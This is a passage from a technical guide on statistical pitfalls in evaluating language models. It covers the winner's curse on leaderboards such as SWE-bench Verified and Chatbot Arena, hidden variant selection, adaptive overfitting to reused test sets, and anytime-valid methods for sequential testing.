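No formula can correct for forking paths, because nobody can count the analyses that an analyst would have run if the results had looked different. *Preregistration* avoids the problem by having the evaluator write down the models, questions, metric, treatment of unreadable answers, family of tests and correction before running anything. The number of tests is then known, so the correction works as intended. The evaluator can still run unplanned analyses, but labels them as exploratory in the report. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* also recommends reporting every configuration tried, including the unfavorable ones.

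When the evaluator doesn't yet know what to look for, preregistration is impractical and a held-out confirmation set works better. The evaluator explores one half of the questions freely, chooses a hypothesis, and tests it once on the untouched half. That test needs no correction for the analyses tried during exploration, however many there were. If the evaluator tests several hypotheses on the second half, the correction covers only those.

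Exploring one half of the questions and testing a single hypothesis on the other half requires twice as many questions as a single planned test. A Bonferroni correction for 28 tests, the number of pairs among eight prompts, also doubles the requirement. With fewer tests, correcting on the full dataset requires fewer questions than holding out half. With 780 tests, the correction triples the requirement, so holding out half requires fewer questions, provided that exploring the first half leads to the right hypothesis.

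The confirmation set must contain new questions, because a second run on the same ones repeats the data noise.

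## How much does selecting the best result inflate its score?

Corrections for multiple testing limit how often an evaluator makes a false claim, but they don't change the winning score, which is usually too high. Suppose ten models are all exactly 80% accurate and each answers 500 questions, so every score has a standard error of 1.8 points. Each score is unbiased on its own, but a leaderboard puts the luckiest model first, so the top score tends to overstate that model's accuracy. This effect is called the *winner's curse*.

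The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top model looks about 2.8 points too good. The inflation is smaller when all the models answer the same questions, because noise that they share doesn't affect the ranking. If any two scores have a correlation of $r$, and $e_k$ is the average highest value in $k$ independent draws from a standard bell curve, the expected inflation is

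$$e_k \times \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1-r}.$$

| Equally good models | $e_k$ | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 points | 3.2 points |

The usual error bar doesn't account for selecting the best result. With ten equally good models and independent errors, the 95% interval around the top score contains that model's true accuracy only 78% of the time. With 50 models, that falls to 28%.

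The winner's curse inflates the winner's score even if nobody runs a significance test and even if the winner really is the best model. This makes it different from a false positive, which is a wrong conclusion about which model is better. A Bonferroni correction would widen the winner's interval but leave it centered on the inflated score.

The inflation is largest when the models' true accuracies are close. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated two models on 500 tasks. When the true accuracies were 50% and 50.5%, the worse model won 43% of the time, and the winning score was 1.2 points too high on average. When they were 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always won, and the expected inflation was less than 0.01 points. Further down a leaderboard, scores tend to be too low instead, because the models with unlucky results rank at the bottom of any group of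 similar ones.

### Estimating the inflation

Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation with a bootstrap that draws fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. For a benchmark with $N$ tasks, they draw $N^{0.9}$, which is 268 when $N$ is 500:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the models' results on each task together.
2. Recompute every model's score on those tasks and rank the models again.
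3. Take the new top model's score on the 268 tasks and subtract its score on the full 500.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{268/500}$, or 0.73, and subtract the result from the published top score.

Step 3 treats the score on the full benchmark as the true accuracy, so the difference measures how lucky the new winner was in that draw. Step 5 is necessary because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500. The same procedure gives an adjustment for second place, third place and so on.

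Drawing all 500 tasks would understate the inflation when the leading models are about equally good. Their observed scores differ by chance, but bootstrapping carries those gaps over as if they were real, so the same model comes first too often. A smaller draw has more noise relative to the gaps, which makes the new ranking closer to random, as it should be.

No formula gives the best number of tasks to draw for every leaderboard. In simulations with closely or widely spaced models, the default exponent of 0.9 gave errors within 8% of the best exponent's. When 100 models were exactly equal, its errors were 47% to 57% larger than the best exponent's, and drawing fewer tasks would have been better.

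### SWE-bench Verified and other leaderboards

Xu and colleagues applied the method to the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard from 27 February 2026. It had 173 entries, each a combination of a model and an agent program, and two of them tied for first place at 79.2%. They estimated the inflation at 0.9 points, so the corrected score for both is 78.3%. The inflation is far smaller than you would expect from the table above for more than 100 models, because the entries differ in ability and tend to fail on the same tasks.

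An inflation of 0.9 points still matters at the top of this leaderboard. The record rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9. This comparison is only a rough guide to which records were real improvements, because the 0.9-point estimate applies to the leaders in February 2026. Each previous record was also probably inflated, so some of the bias cancels when one record is subtracted from the next. A paired test of each new record against the previous one would be more direct.

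The same resamples show how uncertain the ranking is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. A *rank interval* covers the middle 80% of the ranks a model occupied. It runs from 1 to 6 for both leaders and from 5 to 21 for the two entries tied for ninth.

Xu and colleagues then group the models into *tiers*. Starting from the top, they add each model to the current tier as long as all the rank intervals in it share at least one rank, and otherwise start a new tier. The leading tier on SWE-bench Verified contains 13 entries, whose intervals all include sixth place. Its size depends on the confidence level, and with 95% intervals it grows to 24. Models in the same tier may not be equally good, but the data don't establish their order.

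Rank intervals can also be too wide, because they come from the smaller draws and are not rescaled. In the simulation with true accuracies of 50% and 60%, the better model ranked first in 96.9% of resamples of 268 tasks, but in only 80.8% of resamples of 41 tasks.

The study covers 14 benchmarks, and these are some of the results for the top score:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted | Models in leading tier |
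|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| LiveBench, coding | 128 | 81 | 86.7% | 85.6% | 2 |
| Tau2, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 1 |
| Tau2, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| LiveBench, instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

The adjustments range from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceed one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. The two largest are on the benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Like the standard error, the inflation halves only when the number of tasks quadruples. For the ten equally good models at the start of this section, keeping the inflation below one point would take about 3,800 questions if the models' errors were independent, or about 1,900 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

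### How well the correction works

To check the method on real data, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks into two random halves. They ranked the models and computed the adjustment on one half, then scored the same models on the other. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark. Before the adjustment, the winner's average scores on the two halves differed by 2.38 points, averaged across the 14 benchmarks. The adjustment reduced this gap to 0.73 points, and it removed about half of the error for second to fifth place.

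These errors are larger than those on the full leaderboards because each half has about 1.4 times as much selection bias. In a simulation of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, where the true accuracies were known, the average inflation was 1.41 points before the correction and 0.21 after. The typical error in a single winner's score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction removes most of the average inflation but doesn't adjust for how lucky a particular winner was.

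The method assumes that the set of models is fixed and that tasks are drawn independently from one population, but it allows any correlation between models on the same task. SWE-bench tasks come from only 12 code repositories, so they may not be independent. In a separate check, changing the resampling to account for repositories raised the adjustment only slightly, from 1.12 points to between 1.16 and 1.20.

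The mathematical guarantee also assumes that models fall into clearly separated groups, with exactly equal accuracy within each group, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation. The method can overcorrect when real gaps are about as large as the noise. In the example with accuracies of 50% and 60%, it subtracted 0.18 points on average although there was almost nothing to correct.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

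Resampling works only if the evaluator has every candidate's results. If a developer privately tests 27 versions of a model and publishes the best one, the public sees only one score.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this practice at Chatbot Arena. From January to March 2025, they ran a script that collected 5,864 of the site's anonymous comparisons and asked the models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard, they traced 27 unreleased models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, but none to academic labs. Meta's 27 appeared in the month before it released Llama 4, and it had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images.

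Models can misidentify their developer, and some built by the site's operators identified themselves as ChatGPT. But the operators didn't dispute the count for Meta in their published reply. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 private variants then published one that took second place. In a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), the operators later said that Meta should have made it clearer that its listed model was customized for human preference. They also listed the version that Meta had released for download as a separate entry.

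The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing raises a score. On Arena's scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes against the other model, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%. The original simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* put the gain at around 100 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that this number came from an arbitrary choice of variance. LMArena's simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

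The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that the original simulation combined two effects. A developer who publishes the best of many variants may have picked one that is truly better or one that was lucky, and only the luck is a bias. In a revised version, Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants, and an appendix treats identical and different variants separately. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Under the appendix's assumptions, the best of 27 variants would have the following average lead over a typical one:

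| Standard deviation of the variants' true scores | Total lead | From luck | From real differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical variants) | 13 points | 13 points | 0 points |
| 10 points | 24 points | 7 points | 17 points |
| 20 points | 42 points | 4 points | 38 points |

The operators are right that luck contributes little once each variant has thousands of votes. For 50 identical variants, the appendix reports a bias of 17.7 points, but its formula gives an upper limit. The exact average is 14.3 points, which is closer to the operators' figure of 11. Most of a large gain would therefore come from Arena's voters actually preferring the selected variant, and the operators argue that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

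Private testing can still make the ranking unfair. A developer with 27 attempts is more likely to find a variant that voters like than a developer with one, so a weaker family of models can rank above a stronger one. A variant that pleases these voters may also be no better at other work. LMArena replied that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone could test several variants, which suggests the existing policy was unclear.

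Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, also submitted Cohere models to the site to measure the effect. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, and the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. This is ordinary noise, which is enough to cause the winner's curse. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least some of it is probably real.

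Singh and colleagues recommended publishing the scores of all variants, including private ones, and limiting each developer to perhaps three private tests at a time. LMArena instead adopted a policy in May 2025 that treated a model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release, if more than ten variants had been in testing at once. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, marks the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately.

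A score based only on votes collected after the variant was chosen has no selection bias, because those votes played no part in the choice. If the score also includes earlier votes, the new votes reduce the bias but don't remove it. With 3,000 votes from before the choice and 2,000 from after it, about 60% of the bias remains.

### How many hidden variants would undermine a claim?

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tested. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before its published lead stops being significant. Their null hypothesis is that none of the developer's variants is truly better than a particular competitor. Under that hypothesis, luck is most likely to produce a large lead when every variant is exactly as good as the competitor, so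 they calculate the probability for that case.

Scale the scores so that each has a standard deviation of 1. Let $\rho_w$ be the correlation between the scores of two variants, and $\rho_b$ the correlation between a variant's score and the competitor's. The probability that the best of $k$ variants leads by more than $m$ is

$$\Pr(\text{lead}>m)=1-\operatorname{E}\big[\Phi(u)^{k}\big], \qquad u=\frac{m-G}{s}, \qquad s^2=1-\rho_w.$$

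Here $G$ is the noise that all the leads share, including the competitor's own luck. It follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $1+\rho_w-2\rho_b$. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below $x$. For a given $G$, the $k$ leads are independent, each with standard deviation $s$, so the $k$th power is the probability that all of them are below $m$. The formula averages this probability over $G$ and subtracts the average from 1 to get the probability that at least one lead exceeds $m$.

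The evaluator increases $k$ until the probability exceeds 5%. The last value before that is the largest number of variants the claim can withstand. Repeating the calculation for different values of $\rho_w$ gives a *sensitivity curve*.

The curve depends on $\rho_w$ because similar variants give a developer fewer independent chances of a lucky score. If all 27 variants gave identical answers, testing them would be the same as testing one. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen consider, 27 correlated variants are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones. The calculation uses the lowest correlation between any two variants, because a set with a high average correlation can still include one unusual variant that gave the developer an extra chance of a lucky score.

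Pooling the questions from several tests can overstate the correlation between models' overall scores. Yang and Chen trained five versions of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and on the mathematics test GSM8K, which has 1,319. Across all the questions, the versions' answers had a correlation of 0.90. But a leaderboard that averages the two accuracies weights both tests equally, and scores on the smaller test, GSM8K, are much noisier. GSM8K accounted for 91% of the variance in the average, and the versions' answers were much less correlated on it, so the correlation between their overall scores was only 0.46.

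That figure assumes that individual questions are sampled at random. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead, the correlation rose to 0.92, because differences in difficulty between subjects affect all five versions alike. The number of hidden variants there could be before a claim no longer holds therefore depends on both the models and the population the questions represent.

### An audit of the Open LLM Leaderboard

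Yang and Chen applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks. They examined 394 claims that a model is better than one ranked next to it. Only three were significant in an ordinary paired test, even before any correction for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

Neighbors among nearly 400 models are bound to have similar scores, so this result says little about larger gaps. It does show that for most adjacent ranks, the number of hidden variants is beside the point. For the few claims that pass the ordinary test, it can be decisive. Yang and Chen assumed 27 variants with a correlation of at least 0.56, and also examined claims near the top of the leaderboard's second version:

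| Claim | Lead in standard errors | Ordinary test | Bonferroni, 27 variants | Correlation of at least 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, rank 1 | 2.61 | Significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Version 1, rank 2 | 3.26 | Significant | Significant | Not applicable |
| Version 1, rank 3 | 1.81 | Significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Version 2, rank 1 | 2.44 | Significant | Not significant | Not significant |
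| Version 2, rank 4 | 3.01 | Significant | Significant | Significant |

The method doesn't apply to the second row because that model's score has a correlation of 0.87 with its competitor's, which is too high for the formula when the assumed correlation between variants is 0.56. The third-ranked model's claim fails with just three hidden variants.

If the top model was chosen from 27 variants, the claim about it holds only if the correlation between variants is at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for errors in the other estimated quantities. Nobody outside the company can check that correlation. In each of the 12 public model families that Yang and Chen selected, the lowest correlation was at most 0.79. Correlations in a private family might be higher, so the claim could still be sound.

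The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, and there is no evidence that any developer on the Open LLM Leaderboard tested that many. Even if a claim fails, the model may well be better than its competitor. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers how many candidates they tested and how they chose them. If the developer disclosed every candidate's results, a max-T test could use measured correlations instead of assumed ones. The curves are valid only if the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any scores, so they don't cover a developer who uses benchmark results to build the next variant.

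## Does repeated use of one test set make its scores unreliable?

A developer who tests 27 finished variants and publishes the best score overstates that variant's accuracy, but only by a limited amount, because the variants were fixed before any scores came in. Developers usually test a prompt, see the score rise, build the next prompt from that one, and test again on the same questions. Each version then depends on earlier scores, which depend partly on which questions happened to be sampled. The resulting gap between a model's score on the reused questions and its generalized accuracy is called *adaptive overfitting*. Unlike contamination, it can occur when the developer sees only the scores and never the answers.

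### A fixed list of models

Hoeffding's inequality says that a model's score on $N$ questions misses its generalized accuracy by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2\epsilon^2N}$. For a list of $k$ models, the chances add up, as in the Bonferroni correction:

$$\Pr(\text{any of the } k \text{ scores is off by more than } \epsilon)\le 2k\,e^{-2\epsilon^2N}.$$

Setting the right side to 5% gives $\epsilon=\sqrt{\ln(40k)/(2N)}$:

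| Models on the list | 500 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 6.1 points | ± 1.4 points |
| 100 | ± 9.1 points | ± 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | ± 10.3 points | ± 2.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | ± 13.2 points | ± 3.0 points |

The margins are wide because the inequality holds for any accuracy and any number of questions. But they grow very slowly with the number of models, and the margin for a million models is only about twice the margin for one.

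Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, point out that this argument fails once the choice of model depends on earlier scores. The bound then has to cover every model the developer might have submitted. A score on 500 questions can take 501 values, so there are $501^{10}$ possible histories of ten scores, and each could lead to a different eleventh model. Using that number for $k$ gives a margin of ± 26 points for the eleventh model. The margin is smaller when the developer has less feedback to overfit to. If the developer had learned only whether each model passed a fixed mark, there would be $2^{10}$ histories and the margin would be ± 10 points.

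### Raising a score with random guesses

Blum and Hardt also show how to exploit the feedback. Suppose a test has $N$ yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and a website returns the total score for any set of answers:

1. Submit $k$ sets of random guesses.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

With 500 questions, the kept sets are right slightly under 52% of the time on average. A majority vote amplifies that small advantage. After $k$ sets of guesses on $N$ questions, the final score is roughly $\Phi(0.56\sqrt{k/N})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the bell-curve probability of a value below $x$. The score is about 60% after 100 sets of guesses, 71% after 500 and 87% after 2,000, but the same method would score 50% on new questions.

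If the attacker had published only the best of the 500 random sets, the score would have been about 57%. Combining the sets inflates the score three times as much.

### Limiting the feedback

One remedy is the *reusable holdout* of Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The developer can use one set of examples freely, while a second set, the holdout, stays behind an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each model the developer wants to check, the algorithm does the following:

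1. Compute the model's average score on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus some random noise, return the score on the open set.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

A developer whose model does equally well on both sets learns only that the scores agree. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single example can affect the answers.

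Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, all the answers are close to the truth until the budget runs out. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them overfit. But the theorem's constants are far from practical. Even with a budget of one, guaranteeing 100 answers to within 5 points with 95% probability takes about 5.5 million holdout examples. They say that the theorem's parameter values are not meant for direct use.

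With looser settings, Thresholdout worked in a simulation. The labels were coin flips, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst chose 500 of 10,000 random attributes by their correlation with the label on both the training set and a holdout of 10,000 examples. A classifier combining them scored over 63% on the reused holdout. With Thresholdout, the reported score stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes were informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

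Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* needs no open set. It is a rule for updating a public leaderboard:

1. Store the best score published so far.
2. When a new submission arrives, compute its score privately.
3. If it beats the stored score by more than a step $\eta$, publish it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$.
4. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

With a step of 5 points, the published score can change only about 20 times, however many submissions arrive. This keeps the number of possible histories small enough for the union bound to work. With $k$ submissions and a well-chosen step, the error in the best score is at most of order $(\ln(kN)/N)^{1/3}$. For 10,000 questions, this limits the error to about 16 points after 1,000 submissions and 17 after 10,000. The 16-point limit is loose, since the random-guess attack would gain only about 7 points after 1,000 submissions, but the attack would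 gain 21 after 10,000.

The guarantee covers only the best score so far. Blum and Hardt chose this narrower goal because, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can accurately score many more than $N^2$ adaptively chosen models.

In practice, they replace the fixed step with one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the best one. In their attack on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard's score became strongly biased, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected from chance. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, and the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so this test shows only that the Ladder does no harm.

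*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can overfit severely on small samples. Participants can also open several accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### Overfitting on real benchmarks

The theory suggested that heavy reuse should have made test-set scores unreliable. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. They repeated the original procedures for collecting and labelling images to create 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then tested existing models on them.

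Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test. The ranking of models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. The best CIFAR-10 model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the weakest dropped from 85.6% to 73.1%. This pattern is evidence against adaptive overfitting as the cause, because newer models had been through more rounds of tuning and should then have lost the most.

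Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They measured how often crowdworkers agreed that an image matched its label, and built three versions of the new ImageNet test:

| Average agreement among crowdworkers | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The original images had 71% agreement, so the first version seemed the closest match, yet it had the largest drop. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this drop to a selection effect. Only about ten workers had rated each image, so the ratings were noisy, and because the candidate images were harder on average than those in the original test, a candidate's high rating was often due to chance. When 40 new workers rated each image, agreement was 85.2% for the original images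 and 80.7% for the replacements. After correcting for this effect, only 3.6 (± 1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Some of the remainder could be overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy equally, which Recht and colleagues could not rule out.

Kaggle provides a cleaner test because it divides each competition's test data into a public part, which participants get scores on throughout, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, 34 of which were scored by accuracy. In all but five of those 34, the average gap between public and private accuracy was within about 2 percentage points, and it was as likely to be negative as positive. The five exceptions had tiny test sets, data from only seven people, or a split that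 wasn't random.

Among the top tenth of submissions, the gap between public and private scores was sometimes larger than chance would explain, but usually under 1 point. One speech-recognition contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test examples, yet its top submissions did slightly better on the private data. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores generally move together over a competition, with exceptions.

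Deliberate tuning to the public score can still change a ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics contest with almost 2,000 participants in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth.

Overfitting may have been so mild for several reasons. Researchers may ignore small gains and build only on clear improvements, a rule the Ladder enforces. Standard training methods also produce a limited range of models, none of which resembles a vote among random guesses. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds that image classifiers make many of the same mistakes, so testing another one creates less of a new chance to score well by luck.

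### Automated tuning of language-model systems

These reasons may not apply to a program that searches for better prompts. It can try thousands of candidates, keep tiny gains, and use the result on each question, not just the total score. Many language-model benchmarks also have far fewer than 10,000 questions.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied how to report a score after such a search. Their method, SIREN, starts once the search has produced a shortlist of prompts:

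1. Freeze the shortlist and take a pool of questions that the search did not use.
2. Split the pool into two halves at random, and score every prompt on one half.
3. Give each prompt a weight proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is its score and $\tau$ is a setting, here 1.
4. Apply those weights to the prompts' scores on the other half.
5. Repeat with ten splits and average the results.

The confidence interval accounts for the effect of each question on both the weights and the held-out scores.

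They tested this on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using 11 open models, four search budgets, and two search methods: random search and DSPy, a framework for optimizing prompts. The table shows the average difference from a reference score, in percentage points:

| Subject and search method | Best prompt's score on the whole pool | Best prompt on one half, scored on the other | SIREN |
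|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

SIREN's advantage is smaller than it looks, because the reference uses SIREN's own weighting rule. With $\tau$ at 1, a prompt that scores 35% gets only 11% more weight than one that scores 25%, so the reference is close to the average of the whole shortlist. Part of the +3.06 therefore reflects that the best prompt really is better than that average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences partly reflect the choice of reporting rule.

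The gap between the first two columns of scores is a better measure of the inflation, because both methods pick the single best prompt but only the first scores it on the questions used to pick it. The gap is 0.7 to 0.9 points in every row. Even this slightly overstates the inflation, because the second method uses only half the questions to pick a prompt and so finds a slightly worse one. The inflation is similar to the mild overfitting on Kaggle.

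However, the search never used these questions, so the experiment measures the effect of one final selection, not of thousands of rounds of feedback from the test set. Evidence from image classifiers and Kaggle contests can't establish the effect of that feedback either. A score on questions that guided an automated search therefore remains suspect until the developer confirms it on new questions.

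### Looking at results as they arrive

An evaluator can also misuse a test without changing the model, by checking the results during a run and stopping when they look decisive. Statisticians call this *optional stopping*. Suppose two models are equally good, and the evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level at equally spaced points:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
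|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |

Ten independent tests would give a false-positive rate of 40%. The rate here is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, but with unlimited looks it reaches 100%.

An evaluator who plans exactly ten looks can use a stricter threshold at each one. To allow any number of looks, the evaluator can treat the test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit and, on each question, bets a fraction $\lambda$ of their current wealth that model A will outscore model B. Their wealth is multiplied by $1+\lambda$ if only A is right, multiplied by $1-\lambda$ if only B is right, and unchanged otherwise. If A is no better than B, the gambler can't expect to make money, and by *Ville's inequality* the chance of their wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. So the evaluator can check after every question and declare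 A better as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

The wealth is an *e-value*, a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In the earlier comparison of two models, model A alone was right on 45 questions and model B alone on 30. With $\lambda=0.2$, the gambler ends with $1.2^{45}\times0.8^{30}$, or about 4.5 units, well below 20.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each question, that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability. One way to construct it is to bet against every possible value and keep those where the wealth has not reached 20. If the bets are averaged over many stake sizes with bell-curve weights, each interval extends approximately

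$$\text{SE}\times\sqrt{(1+x)\,\ln\frac{1+x}{0.05^2\,x}}$$

either side of the estimate. Here $x$ is a constant chosen in advance, divided by the number of questions so far. The interval is narrowest, relative to the standard error, when $x$ is about 0.12. For a score of 400 out of 500, the cost of looking early is:

| Looks allowed | Standard errors either side | 95% interval | Questions needed for equal width |
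|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.96 | ± 3.5 points | 1.0 times |
| Ten, planned in advance | 2.56 | ± 4.6 points | 1.7 times |
| Any number | 3.04 | ± 5.4 points | 2.4 times |

In return, the evaluator can stop very early when the difference is large.

### Leaderboards that stay valid at every look

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, extend the betting method to a whole leaderboard. *Anytime-valid* methods like theirs keep their error rate however often people look. After each question, the procedure is:

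1. For every ordered pair of models, update the wealth of a bet that one is better than the other. Each wealth is the average for five gamblers with different stakes, because nobody knows the best stake in advance.
2. List every possible ordering of the models, including ties. For each ordering, average the wealths of the bets that should lose if it is correct.
3. Permanently discard any ordering whose average reaches 20.
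4. Report only the ranks and comparisons on which all the remaining orderings agree.

With at least 95% probability, the true ordering is not ruled out, and in that case every reported statement is correct. Averaging the wealths is valid even though all the models answer the same questions. Three models have 13 possible orderings and eight have 545,835, so listing them all is impractical for larger leaderboards. Integer programming can find the same confirmed comparisons without listing every ordering, and Khosravi and Huo also offer a simpler method that may confirm fewer.

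In a simulation with six equally good models, 2,000 questions and 200 checks of the results, ordinary rank intervals were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test, compared with 1.6% for the new method. With a single planned check, the ordinary intervals were wrong in fewer than 4% of runs.

Khosravi and Huo measure the method's drawback by how many comparisons it can confirm, not by interval width. They replayed results for the 20 highest-scoring models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Halfway through, the method had confirmed 50% of the true differences on MMLU but none on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. It matched or beat the strongest ordinary method at a planned halfway look on five of the six benchmarks, but ordinary methods confirm more at earlier looks.

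The method can also save computation by dropping a model once its position is clear. Identifying the top three of 395 models on MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation, mainly because most of the models were far from the top.

In these replays, the "true" order is the order of the recorded scores on the full benchmark. The method's uncertainty about that order decreases as fewer questions remain, but a second run of the same models could still produce a different order. For human votes, Sargent and colleagues' ranking method is valid only at one time chosen in advance.

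Khosravi and Huo's guarantee also requires a fixed set of models. An evaluator may drop a model after seeing early results, but the guarantee does not hold if a developer uses those results to build and enter a better one.

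## What does an analysis look like when several of these problems occur together?

Suppose a developer tests three new prompts, A, B and C, against the current one. Each prompt answers the same 500 questions once, and an LLM judge marks every answer right or wrong. A paired comparison with the baseline gives:

| Prompt | Judged gain | Standard error | p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
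| A | 4 points | 1.5 points | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| B | 3 points | 1.5 points | 0.046 | 0.025 (stop) |
| C | 1 point | 1.5 points | 0.5 | – |

A and B both look significant, but only A remains significant after Holm's correction. The judge accepted only A's answer on 39 questions and only the baseline's on 19.

The developer then draws 200 of the 500 questions at random, and human raters mark both A's answer and the baseline's:

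| | Humans: only A right | Humans: same result | Humans: only baseline right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: only A right | 12 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Judge: same result | 15 | 145 | 16 | 176 |
| Judge: only baseline right | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 27 | 151 | 22 | 200 |

A leads by 8 of these questions (4 points) when the judge grades them and by 5 (2.5 points) when humans do. Prediction-powered inference estimates A's gain at 2.5 points, with a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% interval from −3.8 to 8.8. The p-value is 0.43, so none of the three gains remains significant.

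The human marks show that the judge's standard error of 1.5 was far too small. They don't show that A is no better than the baseline, since the interval still includes the original 4 points. They also don't show that the judge favors A, because its 1.5-point overstatement of A's lead on the labelled questions has a standard error of 3.0.

### Which error dominates

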